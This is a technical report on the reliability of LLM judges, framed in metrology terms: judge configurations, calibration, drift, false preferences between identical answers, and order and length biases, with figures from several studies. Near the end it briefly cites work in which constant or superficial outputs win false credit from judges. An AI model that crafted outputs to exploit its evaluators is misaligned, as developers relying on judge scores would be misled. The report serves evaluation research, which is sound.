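# LLM judges as measuring instruments: calibration, drift and cross-sensitivity

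## The LLM judge as a measuring instrument

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores the output of other systems, or compares two outputs and picks the better one. Developers use judges for questions that no simple program can answer, such as whether a summary is faithful, a reply to a customer is helpful, or a post fits what a reader asked for. People can answer these questions too, but that takes time and money. Benchmark results, model choices and product monitoring now depend on judge scores, so it matters how judges behave as measuring instruments.

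The use of LLM judges spread after 2023, when Zheng and colleagues published work on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, and Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) credits that work with showing that LLM judging was practical at scale, and notes that it had already documented sensitivity to presentation.

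A recent example from Meta is *Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a feature of the social network Threads that lets users steer their feed with requests in plain language. An LLM judge scored and labelled posts for two comparisons. In the first, the full system found 7.73 posts per 20 slots that scored above a quality bar, against 6.61 for a simpler version. In the second, switching on a reranking step cut the share of labelled posts judged irrelevant from 4.78% to 2.80%.

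### From prompt to verdict

To produce a judgement, a program first fills a template with the task, the answer or answers, and a rubric, which is a set of written instructions on what quality to judge and what each mark means. The judge model then generates text in response, and a parser, usually a few lines of code, extracts the verdict.

In single-answer scoring, the verdict is a number or a category. Meta's judge takes a request and a post and returns Irrelevant, Partial or Relevant; it also produces a continuous score between 0 and 1. In pairwise choice, the judge receives two answers, and Usami and colleagues allow four outcomes: first, second, tie or invalid. A tie may mean that the judge found no difference, or that the difference was smaller than the rubric requires. Invalid means that the parser found no verdict in the required form. In one of their experiments, a valid reply was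 exactly one JSON object naming A, B or tie as the winner. A reply with an extra key, or with formatting marks around the object, counted as invalid even if a human reader could easily see which answer the judge had chosen.

### The judge configuration

The parser's rules can decide the result. When Usami and colleagues ran a compressed version of the model Devstral Small 2 as a judge, 211 of its 612 replies (34.5%) were wrapped in code-block formatting, which broke the required form. Counting those replies as failures would cap the judge at 65.5% success, however good its verdicts were, while dropping them would leave 401 replies that may not be a fair sample. Usami and colleagues reported no scores for that judge because they had set a ceiling of 1% invalid output in advance. The same ceiling excluded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from an earlier study, with 33 invalid outputs in 612, although it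 had picked the right answer 98% of the time under a neutral rubric. A more forgiving parser might have rescued most of the 211 replies, but the scores would then have come from a different instrument.

Hence their definition. A judge configuration is the tuple

J = (checkpoint, chat template, rubric, decoder, parser, serving backend),

where the checkpoint is one exact set of model weights, the chat template is the format that wraps the text, the decoder covers settings such as temperature (how much randomness goes into each word), and the serving backend is the system that runs the model. A change to any component creates a new configuration. Wang and colleagues give a similar list for what they call the complete instrument: model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding and threshold. Their list omits the parser and the backend but includes the scale and the cut-off, which any reader of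 a pass rate needs to know.

Changing only the rubric can greatly change a judge's verdicts. On 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that marks one answer as better, a judge built on the model Qwen2.5-32B chose the marked answer in 82.4% of comparisons under a neutral rubric and 58.8% under a stricter one, with the same weights. Smaller changes to the prompt can also affect verdicts. In an exploratory check on 32 items, Usami and colleagues varied only whether the prompt displayed a reference that was not eligible to win. For one judge, correct ties between equivalent programs fell from 100% to 85.9%, while correct choices between a working and a faulty program rose from 92.2% to 98.4%. The check is small, and its fixed schedule leaves room for other explanations, but it is some evidence against assuming that the material around the judged answers has no effect.

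A score therefore depends on the whole pipeline, not only on the evaluated model. "Model X scored 7.9" is an incomplete statement, and two teams that name the same judge model may be using different instruments. Published work often doesn't give readers enough detail to tell. Wang and colleagues list the components of an instrument but withhold their own prompt, model version and decoding settings as proprietary. Even a team that discloses everything can't fully identify a judge it uses through an API. Usami and colleagues could verify the model name that the service reported, but could not confirm that the weights stayed the same.

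### Terms from metrology

Metrology, the science of measurement, has words for the ways an instrument can go wrong. The definitions here follow the third edition of the usual reference, the International Vocabulary of Metrology, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012). A draft revision, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, went to ballot in April 2026, so some wording may change. In the table, the measurand is the quantity that someone intends to measure, and the indication is the instrument's raw reading.

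| Term | Meaning in metrology | Counterpart for an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Relating the known values of measurement standards to the instrument's indications, then using that relation to turn new indications into results | Fitting a map from judge scores to reference labels, then applying it to new scores |
| Instrumental drift | Change in the indication over time because the instrument's own properties change | Change over time in how the judge scores the same items |
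| Influence quantity | Something that leaves the measured quantity alone but alters the relation between indication and result | Answer order, length or style, where the rubric gives them no weight |
| Selectivity | Independence of the measured values from other quantities that are present | Absence of cross-sensitivity, the response to features outside the construct |
| Zero error | Error at a measured value of zero | Preference between two identical answers, or "dark current" |
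| Resolution | Smallest change in the quantity that visibly changes the indication | Ability to tell levels of quality apart |
| Repeatability | Agreement of repeated measurements with the same procedure, system and conditions over a short time | Agreement of one unchanged judge configuration with itself over repeated runs |

Some of these pairs fit better than others. The influence quantity fits well, and it settles a common argument about whether a judge is at fault for giving longer answers higher marks. One example in JCGM's entry on influence quantity is a micrometer measuring a steel rod. The micrometer's temperature is an influence quantity because it disturbs the reading, but the rod's own temperature can be part of the definition of the length being measured. Whether answer length is an influence quantity likewise depends on the rubric. If the rubric covers only factual accuracy,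 a judge that gives longer answers higher marks has a fault. Some of that preference is legitimate if the rubric includes thorough coverage, but nobody can say how much without first defining what the judge is supposed to measure. JCGM's entry on variation due to an influence quantity also describes a test that applies to judges: hold the measured value fixed, give the influence quantity two values in turn, and take the difference in the indication. Showing a judge the same two answers in both orders follows this procedure.

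JCGM's definition of instrumental drift excludes changes in the thing being measured and changes in any recognised influence quantity. A falling average score on a product dashboard is therefore not evidence of drift by itself, because the product may have got worse. The definition is harder to apply to hosted judges. If a provider replaces the weights but keeps the model's name, the user strictly speaking has a new instrument, but the change looks like drift in the old one.

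The concept of zero error applies less closely to an LLM judge. If a kitchen scale reads two grams when empty, its owner can subtract two grams from each reading. A judge's preference between identical answers is measured by how often it picks one over the other, so there is no offset to subtract from a single verdict.

### What psychometrics and signal detection add

Human raters form an overall impression of what they measure, which instruments in physics usually do not. Psychometrics, the study of mental and educational measurement, has terms for the consequences. Severity is a rater's systematic tendency to mark lower or higher than the reference. Its closest equivalent in metrology is instrumental bias, the average of repeated indications minus a reference value. Halo occurs when a general impression influences marks on criteria that should be judged separately, for example when good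 writing raises an answer's mark for accuracy. A judge that scores five rubric criteria in one reply could show halo, and five highly correlated marks would then hold much less information than they appear to.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, treats the rater as one source of variance among several. When models answer items and raters score the answers, the total variance on the underlying scale is a sum:

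total = model + item + rater + (model × item) + (model × rater) + (item × rater) + (model × item × rater).

The rater term represents the judge's severity. A harsh judge lowers every model's score equally, which leaves the ranking intact. The model × rater term does more damage to a leaderboard because it represents harshness towards some models and leniency towards others. The chapter also warns that reliability analysis does not detect systematic bias, such as a judge's preference for the first position. It compares such bias to a thermometer that always reads two degrees high, where repeating the reading cannot expose the error because the readings are perfectly consistent.

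Signal detection theory distinguishes between sensitivity, which is how well an observer separates a signal from its absence, and threshold, which is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a signal. A judge that returns many ties may be poor at telling the answers apart, or it may be good at this but have a high threshold. The count of correct choices doesn't show which is the case. Usami and colleagues make this point about strict rubrics, which can reduce false preferences by moving the threshold, lowering sensitivity, or both.

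JCGM reserves the word "sensitivity" for the change in an indication divided by the change in the measured quantity. To avoid confusion, this report uses two narrower terms. Target sensitivity is the rate at which a judge picks the better answer at a given quality gap, with ties counted as misses, so it depends on the threshold. Resolution is the ability to tell levels of quality apart, regardless of the threshold.

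### Why an agreement figure is not enough

Most papers that validate a judge report one number for its agreement with people. That number can be the same for a lenient judge and a severe one. In an invented example, human raters give five answers marks of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 out of ten. A lenient judge gives the same answers 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10, and a severe judge gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Each judge's marks have a correlation of 1.0 with the human marks, and each judge puts all ten possible pairs of answers in the same order as the humans do.

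With a pass mark of 7, the humans pass one of the five answers, the lenient judge passes three, and the severe judge passes none. The lenient judge's average is 7.2 against the humans' 5.2, and none of its marks match theirs. Its agreement with the humans could truthfully be reported as 100% (on order) or 0% (on marks), but neither figure is enough to work out that its marks should be lowered by two. The severe judge has the same two figures and needs the opposite correction.

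Either judge could choose the best of five answers, but neither can be used to report a pass rate until someone corrects the level. Wang and colleagues state the general rule that agreement or correlation does not calibrate a numeric score or a new operating point, and they follow it. In a blinded audit, human labels confirmed 94.4% of the posts their judge labelled Relevant (interval 88.8% to 98.9%), but that figure covers only the categorical gate. The comparison of 7.73 with 6.61 posts used a cut-off of 0.8 on the continuous score. Nobody had chosen that cut-off from human labels, so the paper calls the outcome "judge-qualified yield" and does not claim human precision for it.

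### Two meanings of calibration

Calibration in the metrological sense corrects the lenient judge in two steps. The first establishes how the judge's scores relate to reference labels, and the second uses that relation to convert new scores. JCGM notes that people often mistake the first step alone for calibration. A paper that only plots judge scores against human marks has completed at most the first step.

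The vocabulary also distinguishes calibration from adjustment, which alters the instrument itself. Rewriting a rubric until the judge's marks match the human ones is an adjustment. This may be sensible, but it produces a new configuration, so any map fitted to the old one no longer applies.

In machine learning, "calibration" usually refers to confidence. A model has good confidence calibration if, for example, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. This is independent of the other kind of calibration. A judge may state its confidence accurately in every pairwise choice and still mark two points too high when it scores answers one at a time. The lenient judge in the example, once corrected, would give accurate marks even if it never stated its confidence.

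The literature uses "calibration" more loosely than either definition. Wang and colleagues call their audit "human calibration", although it estimates the precision of one gate and does not fit a map. Usami and colleagues describe MT-Bench's report of ties on identical answers as a calibration check, but in metrology it would be a test for zero error.

### Where the analogy fails

Helpfulness has no unit of measurement. A kilogram on one scale is a kilogram on another because a documented chain of calibrations links both scales to a common standard, and no such chain exists for the quality of an answer. Judge scores come closest to what JCGM calls an ordinal quantity, which is defined by a conventional procedure and allows ranking but no arithmetic. Its examples include Rockwell hardness and abdominal pain rated from zero to five. Differences between ordinal values have no physical meaning,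 so correcting a lenient judge by subtracting two points assumes that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 7 to 8, which nobody has shown. Almost everyone averages judge scores anyway, and the averages can still be useful, but a gap of 0.3 points between two systems doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in quality.

The rubric causes a deeper problem. A rod has a length whether or not anyone measures it, but the construct that a judge measures exists only as the rubric defines it. The rubric is also part of the judge, so editing it changes both the instrument and the measurand. Qwen2.5-32B's drop from 82.4% to 58.8% under the strict rubric counted as failure against the benchmark's labels. Whether the extra ties would be right for some other notion of quality is a separate question, as Usami and colleagues acknowledge, and needs its own evidence.

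For some constructs, the right verdict can be established without a rater. The same researchers built 96 small programming tasks, each with a correct program, an equivalent one and a faulty one, and checked the programs on all 51,960 permitted inputs. This construct is narrow, because the check doesn't show which program a person would prefer.

For most uses the reference is a set of human labels, which are themselves ratings. Wang and colleagues collected 900 blinded ratings on 300 pairs of requests and posts, three for each pair. The raters were unanimous on 118 pairs. Four pairs lacked enough evidence to decide, and a seventh rater supplied the final label for the remaining 178. One person therefore decided the reference label for about 60% of the 296 usable pairs. Some of the disagreement may be carelessness, but some pairs allow more than one defensible rating. JCGM acknowledges a similar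 problem in metrology, where an incomplete definition of a quantity leaves a set of true values instead of a single one. That set is usually narrow enough to ignore for the length of a steel rod, but for "relevant to this request" it can cover two of the three available labels. The 94.4% precision of Meta's gate is measured against the label the panel settled on, even where another label was defensible.

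## What a judge reports when there is no difference to find

The null test asks a judge to compare an answer with an exact copy of itself, so the correct verdict, a tie, is known without human raters. A tester puts the same answer in both slots of the judge's template and runs the judge with its normal rubric, parser and settings. The rubric has to allow ties. The tester repeats this with many different answers, and the fraction of trials in which the judge names a winner is its dark current. The term comes from light detectors, in which a small current flows even in complete darkness.

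If the rubric doesn't allow a tie, the judge must name a winner every time, and the test shows only which position it favours. Benchmarks for judges often give no credit for ties. *JudgeBench* (2024), a set of 350 questions, presents each pair of answers in both orders and marks a judge wrong if it returns a tie both times, on the grounds that it is guessing or can't tell the answers apart. This makes sense when one answer is better, but such a benchmark doesn't penalise a judge for reporting a difference between equally good answers.

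The tester also needs a rule for invalid replies, because dropping them can bias the sample. In their study of code, Usami and colleagues therefore counted an invalid reply to an identical pair as a failure, just like a false preference.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) mentioned in passing, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, that their judges always returned a tie for two identical answers. Later work has shown that whether judges return a tie depends on what the answers contain.

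### Ordinary text and empty inputs

Usami and colleagues now define dark current, the rate of false preferences between identical answers, separately for ordinary text, where both slots hold the same real answer, and for edge inputs, where both hold an empty string or only whitespace. Empty pairs usually come from a fault elsewhere, such as a timeout or a crashed model, and a line of code can catch them before they reach the judge.

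The researchers learned to separate the two from their own first experiment, the controlled study. Its judges were three open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download: Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. All three ran at temperature 0. Each judge received 120 null calls in three groups, or strata, of 40: ordinary text, empty strings and whitespace. (The study also included different answers of equal quality and a quality ladder, which later sections cover.)

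The first version of the paper, from June 2026, reported a dark current of 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B. The October revision splits the same 120 calls by stratum. Llama-3.1-8B named a winner in all 40 calls with empty strings and all 40 with whitespace, but in none of the 40 with ordinary text. Without this breakdown, most readers would take the June figure to mean that the judge prefers one of two identical answers two times out of three, whatever the answers contain.

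The pooled rate of 0.667 mostly reflects the makeup of the test set. This judge failed on every blank pair and on no ordinary one, so its rate equals the share of null calls that were blank, which was 80 of 120. If one call in ten had been blank, the same judge would have scored 0.1. A pooled rate is useful only if the mix of inputs in the test matches the mix the judge will receive in use, and hardly any product sends its judge two blank pairs for every ordinary one.

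The 80 failures are also weaker evidence than 80 independent failures would be. Each of the two blank strata repeats a single prompt 40 times, and a model at temperature 0 will usually give the same reply to the same prompt, so the 40 calls provide little more evidence than one call. The researchers found that the judge fails on one empty prompt and one whitespace prompt. A standard 95% interval for 80 out of 120, about 0.58 to 0.74, therefore makes the failure rate look more precisely measured than it is.

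The failure on blank inputs can still matter, because if a crash leaves two competing systems with empty answers, a judge like this one will record a win for one of them. Usami and colleagues treat this result as a separate check on the pipeline, and include it in their estimate of a judge's overall risk only where blank answers are a valid event in deployment.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* has kept its title, but it now has little evidence that judges name a winner between identical texts when the texts aren't empty. Four of its later studies, on benchmark answers and code, report enough detail to add up the counts. In 2,362 comparisons of identical, non-empty answers, a judge named a winner twice. That total combines six models and several rubrics, so it is not a rate for any of them, but it gives little reason to think the problem is widespread.

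Even a judge with some dark current on ordinary text would do little direct harm, because identical answers are uncommon. To illustrate the effect in deployment, Usami and colleagues assumed that identical pairs make up 0%, 1% or 5% of all comparisons. At 5%, a judge with a dark current of 0.02 would produce one false win per thousand comparisons. The null test is more useful as an easy way to find judges with serious faults.

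### How much a clean result proves

A judge that ties on every identical pair in a test may still have a dark current above zero. Suppose its true rate of false preferences is p, and the trials are independent. The chance of a tie on one trial is 1 − p, so the chance of n ties in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

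upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For a count of zero in n trials, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) one-sided 95% upper bound is roughly 3/n. If the true rate were higher than the exact bound, a count of zero would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Trials, all ties | Upper bound on dark current |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.259 |
| 40 | 0.072 |
| 59 | 0.0495 |
| 96 | 0.031 |
| 102 | 0.029 |
| 485 | 0.006 |

In their later studies, Usami and colleagues set a limit of 0.05 in advance. Forty trials are too few to meet it, even if every verdict is a tie, because a judge that reports a difference in 5% of such trials would still produce 40 ties in a row about 13% of the time. Meeting the limit takes at least 59 trials, all of them ties. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take 299.

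The formula assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the inputs the judge will receive in use, but the controlled study contains only 10 synthetic tasks, so its 40 calls with ordinary text can't be 40 independent tasks. Counting one trial per task would raise the bound from 0.072 to 0.259, which is too loose to be useful. The right figure is probably between the two, but finding it requires knowing how similarly the judge behaves across calls on the same task.

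Each bound also applies to only one judge configuration under one rubric. A team that tests many configurations will eventually pass a bad one by chance. Usami and colleagues guard against this with Holm's method, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. A judge with a true rate of 5% would give 102 ties in a row with probability 0.0053. In a family of four tests, Holm's method raises that to 0.0214, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

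One configuration did not pass. On 102 benchmark tasks with a neutral rubric, gpt-oss-120b named a winner for two of the 102 identical pairs. The observed rate was about 2%, well under the limit, but the upper bound was 6.0%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, two or fewer false preferences would occur in about 11% of such tests, which is too often to rule that rate out.

The same data are just as compatible with a very good judge. A lower bound calculated the same way is about 0.0035, so the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 300 to one in 17. Usami and colleagues therefore describe the configuration as "not certified" rather than defective. The result depends as much on the size of the test as on the judge. Two false preferences in 124 trials would have met the limit if the researchers had planned a test of that size. Adding trials afterwards until the bound looks acceptable would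 invalidate the 95% confidence level.

Both of these verdicts favoured the first slot, and both came from the benchmark's section on precise instruction following, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern. The same model tied on all 102 pairs under the strict rubric, and on all 96 identical pairs under each rubric in the study of computer code. A pass with one rubric or one type of material is therefore no substitute for testing the configuration that a team plans to use.

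### Different answers of equal quality

A judge can pass the null test without assessing quality. It only has to detect that the two texts are identical, which a simple program could do more reliably. In practice, judges nearly always compare texts that differ, so to report a correct tie they must determine that the differences don't matter.

Judges are much less reliable at calling ties when two answers are different but equally good than when they are identical. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge in the controlled study tied on all 120 null calls, but it named a winner in 26% of comparisons between different answers that the researchers had built to be equally good. Zheng and colleagues found a similar contrast in 2023. They sampled two answers to each question from the same model at the same settings and showed each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for only 65% of these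 pairs, although it always tied on identical answers.

Two answers from one model are equally good on average, but one may be better in a given pair, so a judge that picks a winner may have found a real difference. A preference can count as false only if someone has first shown that the two answers are equally good.

For computer code, a program can do this. Usami and colleagues' "finite-domain code study" used the 96 exhaustively checked programming tasks from the previous section, which they made from eight templates with 12 settings each. Every task has a reference program, an equivalent one written in different syntax, and a faulty one.

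The judges were Qwen3.8, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron. For each task and rubric, each judge made five comparisons: the reference program against itself once, and against the equivalent program and the faulty program in both orders. The neutral rubric defined the better program as the one correct on more of the permitted inputs. The strict rubric also required a material functional advantage and allowed a tie when the evidence was insufficient. Both rubrics excluded style, length and efficiency.

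The faulty programs are essential because a script that always printed "tie" would get a perfect score on identical and equivalent programs. A good null result is therefore informative only if the judge can also find real differences in similar material.

All three models did well at both recognizing equivalent programs and finding faults. Under each rubric, every judge declared a tie on all 96 identical pairs and on all 96 equivalent pairs in both orders. Across the 1,152 comparisons between different but equivalent programs, there were no false preferences. When one program was faulty, gpt-oss-120b always chose the correct one. Qwen3.8 did so in 96.4% of comparisons under the neutral rubric and 95.3% under the strict one. Under the neutral rubric, it missed one fault in one order and six in the other. Nemotron also cleared the researchers' threshold for finding faults under both rubrics.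 It returned one invalid reply in 960 calls, which they counted as a failure.

These results show that an LLM judge can recognise equal quality in texts that look different, at least under very favourable conditions. The programs were short and simple, and the rubrics named a single criterion with a definite answer. The 96 tasks also come from only eight templates, so they amount to fewer than 96 independent trials, and the bound of 0.031 for identical programs is optimistic. The researchers estimated uncertainty by resampling the observed results, but gpt-oss-120b had a perfect score, and resampling a list of successes can only produce successes. Its interval therefore runs from 100% to 100%, which gives no information about how it would do on harder code.

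In the previous section's 32-task check, Qwen3.8 reported fewer correct ties under the neutral rubric when the prompt displayed an ineligible program. Under the strict rubric, its correct ties fell only from 100% to 96.9%, and gpt-oss-120b lost none under either rubric.

Usami and colleagues prepared 51 items for a comparable test in natural language but left the test out because no human raters had yet labelled them. The labels were needed because a paraphrase can be clearer than the original or lose a qualification that matters. If the study had simply assumed that the two versions were equal, it could have counted a judge's correct preference as an error. The paper therefore has no validated rate of false preference for different but equally good answers in ordinary prose, which is what most judges read.

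Human votes offer a rougher check. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to judge pairs of real chatbot answers on which people had already voted. GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of the single-turn pairs a tie, and the paper reports that it had great difficulty recognising ties, including cases where both answers were poor. The paper compared it with an automatic method that scores answers by the facts, or "nuggets", they contain. Because GPT-4.1 rarely called a tie, it agreed with the human voters on more clear winners than the nugget method did (2,298 against 1,862), but it also picked the opposite winner more often (1,102 against 817).

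A human vote for a tie is weaker evidence of no difference than an exhaustive check of a program, because the voter may have overlooked a difference or not cared about it. These figures show that GPT-4.1 tends to avoid ties, but they can't establish how many of its preferences were false.

### Null inputs in single-answer scoring

A judge that scores one answer at a time has no pair to compare, so the closest equivalent of the null test is to give it an answer with nothing to assess, such as an empty string, a placeholder, random characters or a reply to a different question. The correct score is partly a matter of convention. Most rubrics would imply the lowest mark, but a separate "cannot be scored" category is often better because an empty answer may come from a broken pipeline rather than a bad model.

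A rubric can specify in advance what a judge should report when there is nothing to score. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) describes automated scoring of students' answers in tests of online reasoning. Its German-language prompt has a rule for problem answers, including empty, gibberish, off-topic or non-serious ones, and the rule refers to a gating criterion where the rubric contains one. Another rule requires the lower mark in borderline cases. Such a gate separates deciding whether there is anything to score from deciding how good it is. Because the gate is part of the judge configuration, it needs to be tested with its own null inputs.

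Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a scoring system with several types of input that contain little or nothing of value. The system marks short written answers about how to handle situations at work or in a group project. LLM judges built on GPT-5 models check each answer for relevant features, and a regression fitted to human ratings turns these features into a mark from 1 to 5. The results therefore apply to the combined system, not to an LLM judge alone. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that built the system.

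Walsh and Ivan took 545 real answers with an average mark of 3.11, altered them and scored them again. In one experiment, they added a sentence that carried no information. When the sentence named the skill that the question was meant to assess, the average was 3.09. When it restated the scenario, the answers became 77% longer and the average was 3.12. Both are good null results, because text that adds no information should not raise the mark. A stock sentence about approaching the situation respectfully and without judgement raised the average to 3.28. They point out that this sentence has some meaning, so part of the increase may be deserved.

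In another experiment, they damaged the text by inserting, deleting or replacing characters at random. With a 30% chance of an edit at each character, the average mark was still 2.98. At 50%, when the text was becoming hard to tell from random strings, it fell to 1.70 on a scale that starts at 1. The standard deviation was 1.01, which is only possible with that average if at least one garbled answer scored above 3, which is close to the average for intact answers. That may not be a fault, because language models can often recover the meaning of badly damaged text. Garbled answers are therefore only partly null, and a high mark for one may reflect content that a human reader would have missed.

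To create off-topic answers, Walsh and Ivan shuffled the answers so that each was scored against the wrong question. This made them irrelevant without changing their fluency or other merits. The wrong question assessed a different skill in one version and the same skill in the other. The same-skill version is the harder test, because the system is still scoring the same features and could reward an answer that shows good teamwork in the wrong scenario. Walsh and Ivan report that the system heavily penalised off-topic answers.

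Very short answers are a less certain case. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), judges scored arguments on disputed questions from 0 to 10. They gave very low scores when the full arguments were replaced with single words such as "Yes" or "Disagree", and the paper concludes that there was little for them to assess. But "Yes" answers a yes-or-no question, and the prompt asked the judge to consider depth as well as accuracy. Under a rubric for accuracy alone, a very low score for a correct one-word answer would be an error.

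Ordinary null inputs do not cover answers designed to exploit the judge. Usami and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by a different Zheng and colleagues in which constant, uninformative outputs earned high win rates on benchmarks. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that superficial answers can also win false credit from judges that have a correct reference answer. The bounds for clean runs hold only if future inputs resemble those in the test, so they do not apply to answers chosen because they differ from those inputs.

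## Cross-sensitivity to order, length and style

A judge that names a winner between two equally good answers has reacted to something other than quality. The number of such verdicts doesn't show whether the judge reacted to an answer's wording or only to its position. A tester can find out by showing the judge each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time.

### The order test

The judge compares the two equally good answers, u and v, in two calls. u is in the first slot in the first call, and v is in the first slot in the second. The judge names a slot each time, so the tester has to convert each reply to the answer in that slot. Skipping this step would reverse the result, because a judge that replies "first" both times has picked u once and v once.

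If every reply is valid, each pair falls into one of four groups:

- Stable: the same answer wins in both orders.
- Positional: the same slot wins in both orders.
- One-sided: the judge names a winner in one order and a tie in the other.
- No preference: the judge returns a tie in both orders.

Usami and colleagues call the share of stable pairs "stable cross-sensitivity" and the share of positional pairs "positional false preference". Raw false preference is the share of single calls in which the judge names a winner. Each pair supplies two calls. A stable or positional pair adds two winners to the count, a one-sided pair adds one, and a pair with no preference adds none. With N pairs, of which S are stable, P positional and O one-sided,

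raw false preference = (2S + 2P + O) / 2N = S/N + P/N + ½ · O/N.

The controlled study included 60 pairs in which both answers met the same checklist requirements and differed only in surface form. A common remedy is to accept a winner only if it wins in both orders and to record a tie otherwise. The last column of the table shows what remains under this remedy.

| Judge | Stable | Positional | One-sided | No preference | Raw false preference | False winners if both orders must agree |
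|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 0.992 | 0.450 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 | 0.258 | 0.000 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B look equally bad by raw false preference, with one naming a winner in all 120 calls and the other in 119. Swapping the answer order removes nearly all of Llama's false winners but leaves 27 for Qwen2.5-14B. Reducing those 27 requires making the answers more alike, changing the rubric or choosing another judge.

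The choice of swapping rule matters for Qwen2.5-32B. Of the 26 pairs in which it showed any preference, 21 were one-sided, meaning it preferred one answer in one order and called a tie in the other. The agreement rule counts all 21 as ties. Some testers instead average the two orders, counting a tie as half a win, which gives one answer in each one-sided pair 0.75 of a win and the other 0.25.

Swapping the order of the answers also doubles the number of calls without making the judge more accurate. Llama-3.1-8B chose by position in 58 of 60 equal pairs. If it also does so when one answer is better, the agreement rule will prevent a wrong verdict but record a tie where there should be a win.

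The 27 stable pairs are weaker evidence that the judge prefers certain wording than the name suggests. A judge that never returned a tie and picked a slot at random in each call would choose the same answer twice in half of all pairs. Qwen2.5-14B was close to that rate, choosing the same answer twice in 27 of the 59 pairs where it named two winners. To show a real response to style, a tester would need to find that the winning answers share a feature, such as a more formal tone. But Llama's 58 positional pairs are far too many to be explained by chance. Both counts come from only 10 tasks, and Usami and colleagues give no confidence intervals for them.

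### Order effects on ordinary answers

A tester can change the order of two answers without editing them, which isn't true of length or style. If the verdict changes with the order, it must be wrong at least once, so the test works on ordinary pairs even if nobody knows whether the two answers are equally good.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench pairs in both orders. They ran every judge at temperature 0 and switched off or limited built-in reasoning where they could, so the results may not hold for judges that reason at length first. They measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the first slot's share of wins. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, whose verdicts were almost perfectly consistent when the same calls were repeated. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, so a good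 result for one model is weak evidence about a cheaper one from the same family.

Position bias measures only a net lean towards one slot, so a judge that follows the first slot on some pairs and the second on others can score close to zero. For 17 of the judges, Norman and colleagues also report the flip rate, the share of pairs for which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020 but a flip rate of 18.1%, almost the same as Qwen 3 8B's 18.9%. Some of MiniMax's flips are probably ordinary variation between runs, because it was much less repeatable than Qwen.

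Order matters more when the choice is difficult. The average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, whose pairs have objectively correct labels. It rose for 13 of the 17 judges, and GPT-4o-mini's tripled to 38.0%. The flip rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to about 2%. These two were also the most accurate judges on JudgeBench, which suggests that judges choose by position when they can't tell which answer is right.

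An alternative to swapping is to randomise the order and call the judge only once per pair, which takes fewer calls. The judge's bias towards one slot then cancels out over many pairs, but it still decides some individual verdicts. Without randomisation, the layout of a benchmark can hide this bias completely. The standard loader for RewardBench, another benchmark for judges, puts the better answer first in every pair, so a judge that always picked the first slot would score 100%. Norman and colleagues randomised the order for this reason.

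A judge can pick the same answer whichever order the two appear in and still be wrong. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, built a test set of 2,092 question-and-answer pairs from exams and other public sources. One answer in each pair is correct, and the other contains a single planted error: a fabricated fact, a reversed logical relation, an overclaim or a missing condition. The judge cannot declare a tie. GPT-4o-mini picked the same answer in both orders for 80.9% of pairs, choosing the correct one for 61.0% and the wrong one for 19.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the wrong answer in both orders for only 1.6% of pairs.

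### Length

To change length while holding quality fixed, a tester adds text that carries no new information. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses the simplest method, in which a program repeats sentences from the answer at its end. The program works in many languages because it only needs to find where sentences end. Exact repeats can't introduce new content, but they are easy to notice, so a judge might pass this test and still favour padding that reads more naturally.

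Li and colleagues used more natural padding. They had GPT-4o expand the wrong answer in each pair to about twice its length while keeping the planted error, and they left the correct answer unchanged. A judge passed only if it chose the correct answer in both the plain and padded versions.

| Judge | Correct on both the plain and the padded version |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o | 62.0% |
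| Llama-3.3-70B | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% |

When the correct answer was shown first, all seven judges chose it on the same 88% of plain pairs, so each judge was at least 88% accurate on those pairs. Padding the wrong answer made some judges much less accurate.

It's less clear that these judges favor length itself. Padding could also make the error harder to spot by surrounding it with more text. The prompt's criteria were "more accurate, complete, and reliable", and a judge may rate a longer answer as more complete. Padding the correct answer instead would help separate these explanations. A judge that rewards length would then choose correctly more often, whereas one that only misses errors in long text would not.

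Norman and colleagues' findings are much more reassuring. On MT-Bench pairs, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They recommend that validation under standard pairwise rubrics no longer prioritize verbosity bias, but warn that they tried only one rubric.

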